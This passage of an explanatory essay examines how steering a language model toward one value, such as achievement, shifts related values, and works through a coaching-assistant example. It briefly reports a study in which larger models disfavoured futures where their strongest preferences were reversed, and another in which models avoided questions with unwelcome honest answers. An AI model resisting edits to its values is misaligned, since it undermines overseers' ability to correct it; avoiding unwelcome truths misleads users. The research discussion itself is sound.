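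The explanation affects what a developer should check. If the model has a coherent value system, she should be able to use the circle to choose which other values to measure. If steering selects a speaker, that speaker may also have a particular tone, political opinions or a greater willingness to obey, none of which appears on the circle. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that inducing everyday values made models validate users more.

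Coherent values would also carry a risk, because consistent priorities can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate reversals of their strongest preferences more negatively. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values edited.

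A developer may be able to change one value alone. When Nie and colleagues included the other values in their survey training, they lowered Qwen3's power ratings and barely moved the rest. But she can't know that she has changed only one value until she measures the others. Circular spillover is easier to manage than spillover without a pattern, because she knows which other values are likely to shift.

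### How the evidence bears on each view

Circular spillover usually appears when researchers build the steering vector by averaging a model's activations, and usually doesn't when they optimise the vector for the model's answers. This counts somewhat against coherence, because an organised system should respond similarly to any push toward power. Abootorabi and colleagues reply that optimised vectors may bypass the model's values. Learned association explains the difference more directly. An average over many value-laden answers picks up whatever they share, including the kind of person who would write them. For developers, this means that two methods with the same gain on the target value can have different side effects.

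The circle is also weaker after instruction tuning. This is a difficulty for the view that the model has coherent values, if that training is supposed to give a chatbot a settled character. Defenders of the view can reply that the tuned model's values may be just as organised, but in a less human way.

Learned association explains this more easily, because the links between values would come from the original text and later training would favour one speaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports that account for four character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, steering directions for these traits appeared within the first 0.22% of training on text and still largely worked after instruction tuning. Later training, especially DPO, suppressed the traits without erasing the directions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found a similar pattern for emotions, which were as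 detectable in base models as in tuned ones. Neither study tested Schwartz's values. A weaker circle doesn't make editing less risky, because a tuned model's values may still shift together in some other pattern.

The circle appears when a prompt states a value but not under a basic prompt, which is the clearest support for learned association. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model may hardly express a persona by default and still express it strongly on request. One would expect this of a model that can take on many personas.

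Defenders of coherence can still reasonably reply that Rozen and colleagues' basic prompts couldn't have revealed a coherent system even if one existed. The human circle describes differences among people, and repeated runs of a basic prompt amount to one respondent. This reply removes an objection to coherence without adding evidence for it. Developers who steer with prompts should worry either way, since spillover appears under the kind of prompt they would write.

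Finally, test items and training texts often carry several values, so some of the association exists before any steering. That favours learned association, or the even simpler explanation that the researcher has partly trained and tested the same thing. A defender of coherence can answer that real acts also serve several values, and that Schwartz ordered the circle on that basis. Abootorabi and colleagues also found that correlations fell but did not disappear when they favoured arguments with a single value. Items that carry several values may exaggerate the measured spillover, but a developer's own training text will probably carry several too, so the practical risk remains.

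Learned association is the better working explanation because it explains these findings with the fewest extra assumptions. It isn't established, since most of the findings could also result from how researchers built the vectors, prompts and items.

### Raising achievement in a coaching assistant

Suppose an operator runs an assistant that coaches people for exams, races and job interviews. She finds it too easily satisfied and wants it to value achievement more. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement, so she probably has room to do this.

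The table lists the main values to check and their predicted cosines with achievement. One column of cosines uses the 20-value circle, and another uses the corrected order of the 19 values. The last column gives an invented example of how each shift might appear in coaching.

| Value | 20-value circle | Corrected 19-value order | Possible effect on the coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power–dominance | +0.95 | +0.95 | Orders the user about |
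| Hedonism | +0.95 | +0.95 | Suggests more treats and rewards |
| Stimulation | +0.81 | +0.79 | Proposes harder or newer challenges |
| Self-direction–action | +0.59 | +0.55 | Encourages users to make their own plans |
| Face | +0.59 | +0.55 | Treats a setback as an embarrassment |
| Conformity–interpersonal | −0.81 | −0.88 | Worries less about upsetting the user |
| Universalism–concern | −0.81 | −0.88 | Ignores fairness to competitors |
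| Humility | −0.95 | −0.99 | Finds a modest result harder to accept |
| Benevolence–caring | −0.95 | −0.40 | Pays less attention to exhaustion |
| Benevolence–dependability | −1.00 | −0.08 | Gives less weight to promises to friends |

The two versions of the circle place benevolence very differently. Dependability, which is part of benevolence, is the exact opposite of achievement in one version and almost unrelated to it in the corrected version. *Value Portrait* reports that prompting GPT-4o toward achievement clearly lowered universalism but barely lowered benevolence. That fits the corrected version better, but it is a single result from an older model, so the operator should measure benevolence herself.

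She might welcome several of these shifts. A coach that proposes harder challenges and encourages users to plan for themselves is probably a better coach. Some loss of interpersonal conformity could also help the coach tell a runner that she won't be ready for a marathon in March, because models tend to avoid unwelcome truths. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would avoid the one with an unwelcome honest answer about 86% of the time.

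Before she starts, the operator should set limits on how far the other values may shift. She could test the steered assistant with a runner who wants to train on a stress fracture, a job candidate who wants to claim a colleague's work, and a student who is happy with a passing grade. These cases test caring, concern for others and humility in the assistant's own writing. If steering works by selecting a speaker, she should also check whether the assistant sounds like a drill sergeant and whether it refuses harmful requests as often as before.

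Chen and Shen recommend developing methods that reduce the side effects of steering, which they call a tax, while preserving the gain on the target value. If the values formed a perfect circle, however, removing all the spillover would also remove the gain. Every value would lie in the same plane, so holding two of them fixed, such as dominance and stimulation, would fix the model's position in that plane and keep achievement from changing. The achievement score could then rise only through something outside that plane, such as a habit of talking about success.

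Values in real models don't form a perfect circle, so part of the gain might remain. But talk about success and attention to a user's efforts can be separate inside a model. When Han and colleagues steered with only the part of their achievement vector specific to prompted answers, the model's frequent words included "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". The neurons specific to unprompted achievement responded to personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, which are closer to what a coach needs to notice.

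Suppressing the spillover also changes how the assistant handles conflicts between values. Suppose a user asks whether to miss a friend's birthday to study. If steering has raised achievement by 10 points and lowered caring by 4, the balance between them has shifted by 14 points. Restoring caring reduces the shift to 10, which may suit the operator. But if the operator also reverses the changes in stimulation, self-direction and interpersonal conformity, the assistant may praise hard work more without becoming more likely to suggest a new challenge or deliver bad news.

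An operator who wants more achievement may have to give up some caring if the model has a tightly organised value system. If steering instead selects a speaker, the operator can look for one who combines the two, such as a demanding teacher who is fond of her students. The training text should contain many such speakers, since *Value Faces* found that opposing values were only weakly opposed in the conversations it analysed.

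To steer toward such a speaker, she could contrast answers from kind, demanding coaches with answers from equally kind coaches who are easily satisfied. Averaging should cancel most of the kindness and leave a vector that raises achievement without pushing directly against caring. She would still have to measure caring afterwards, because the demanding answers might be colder than their writers intended.
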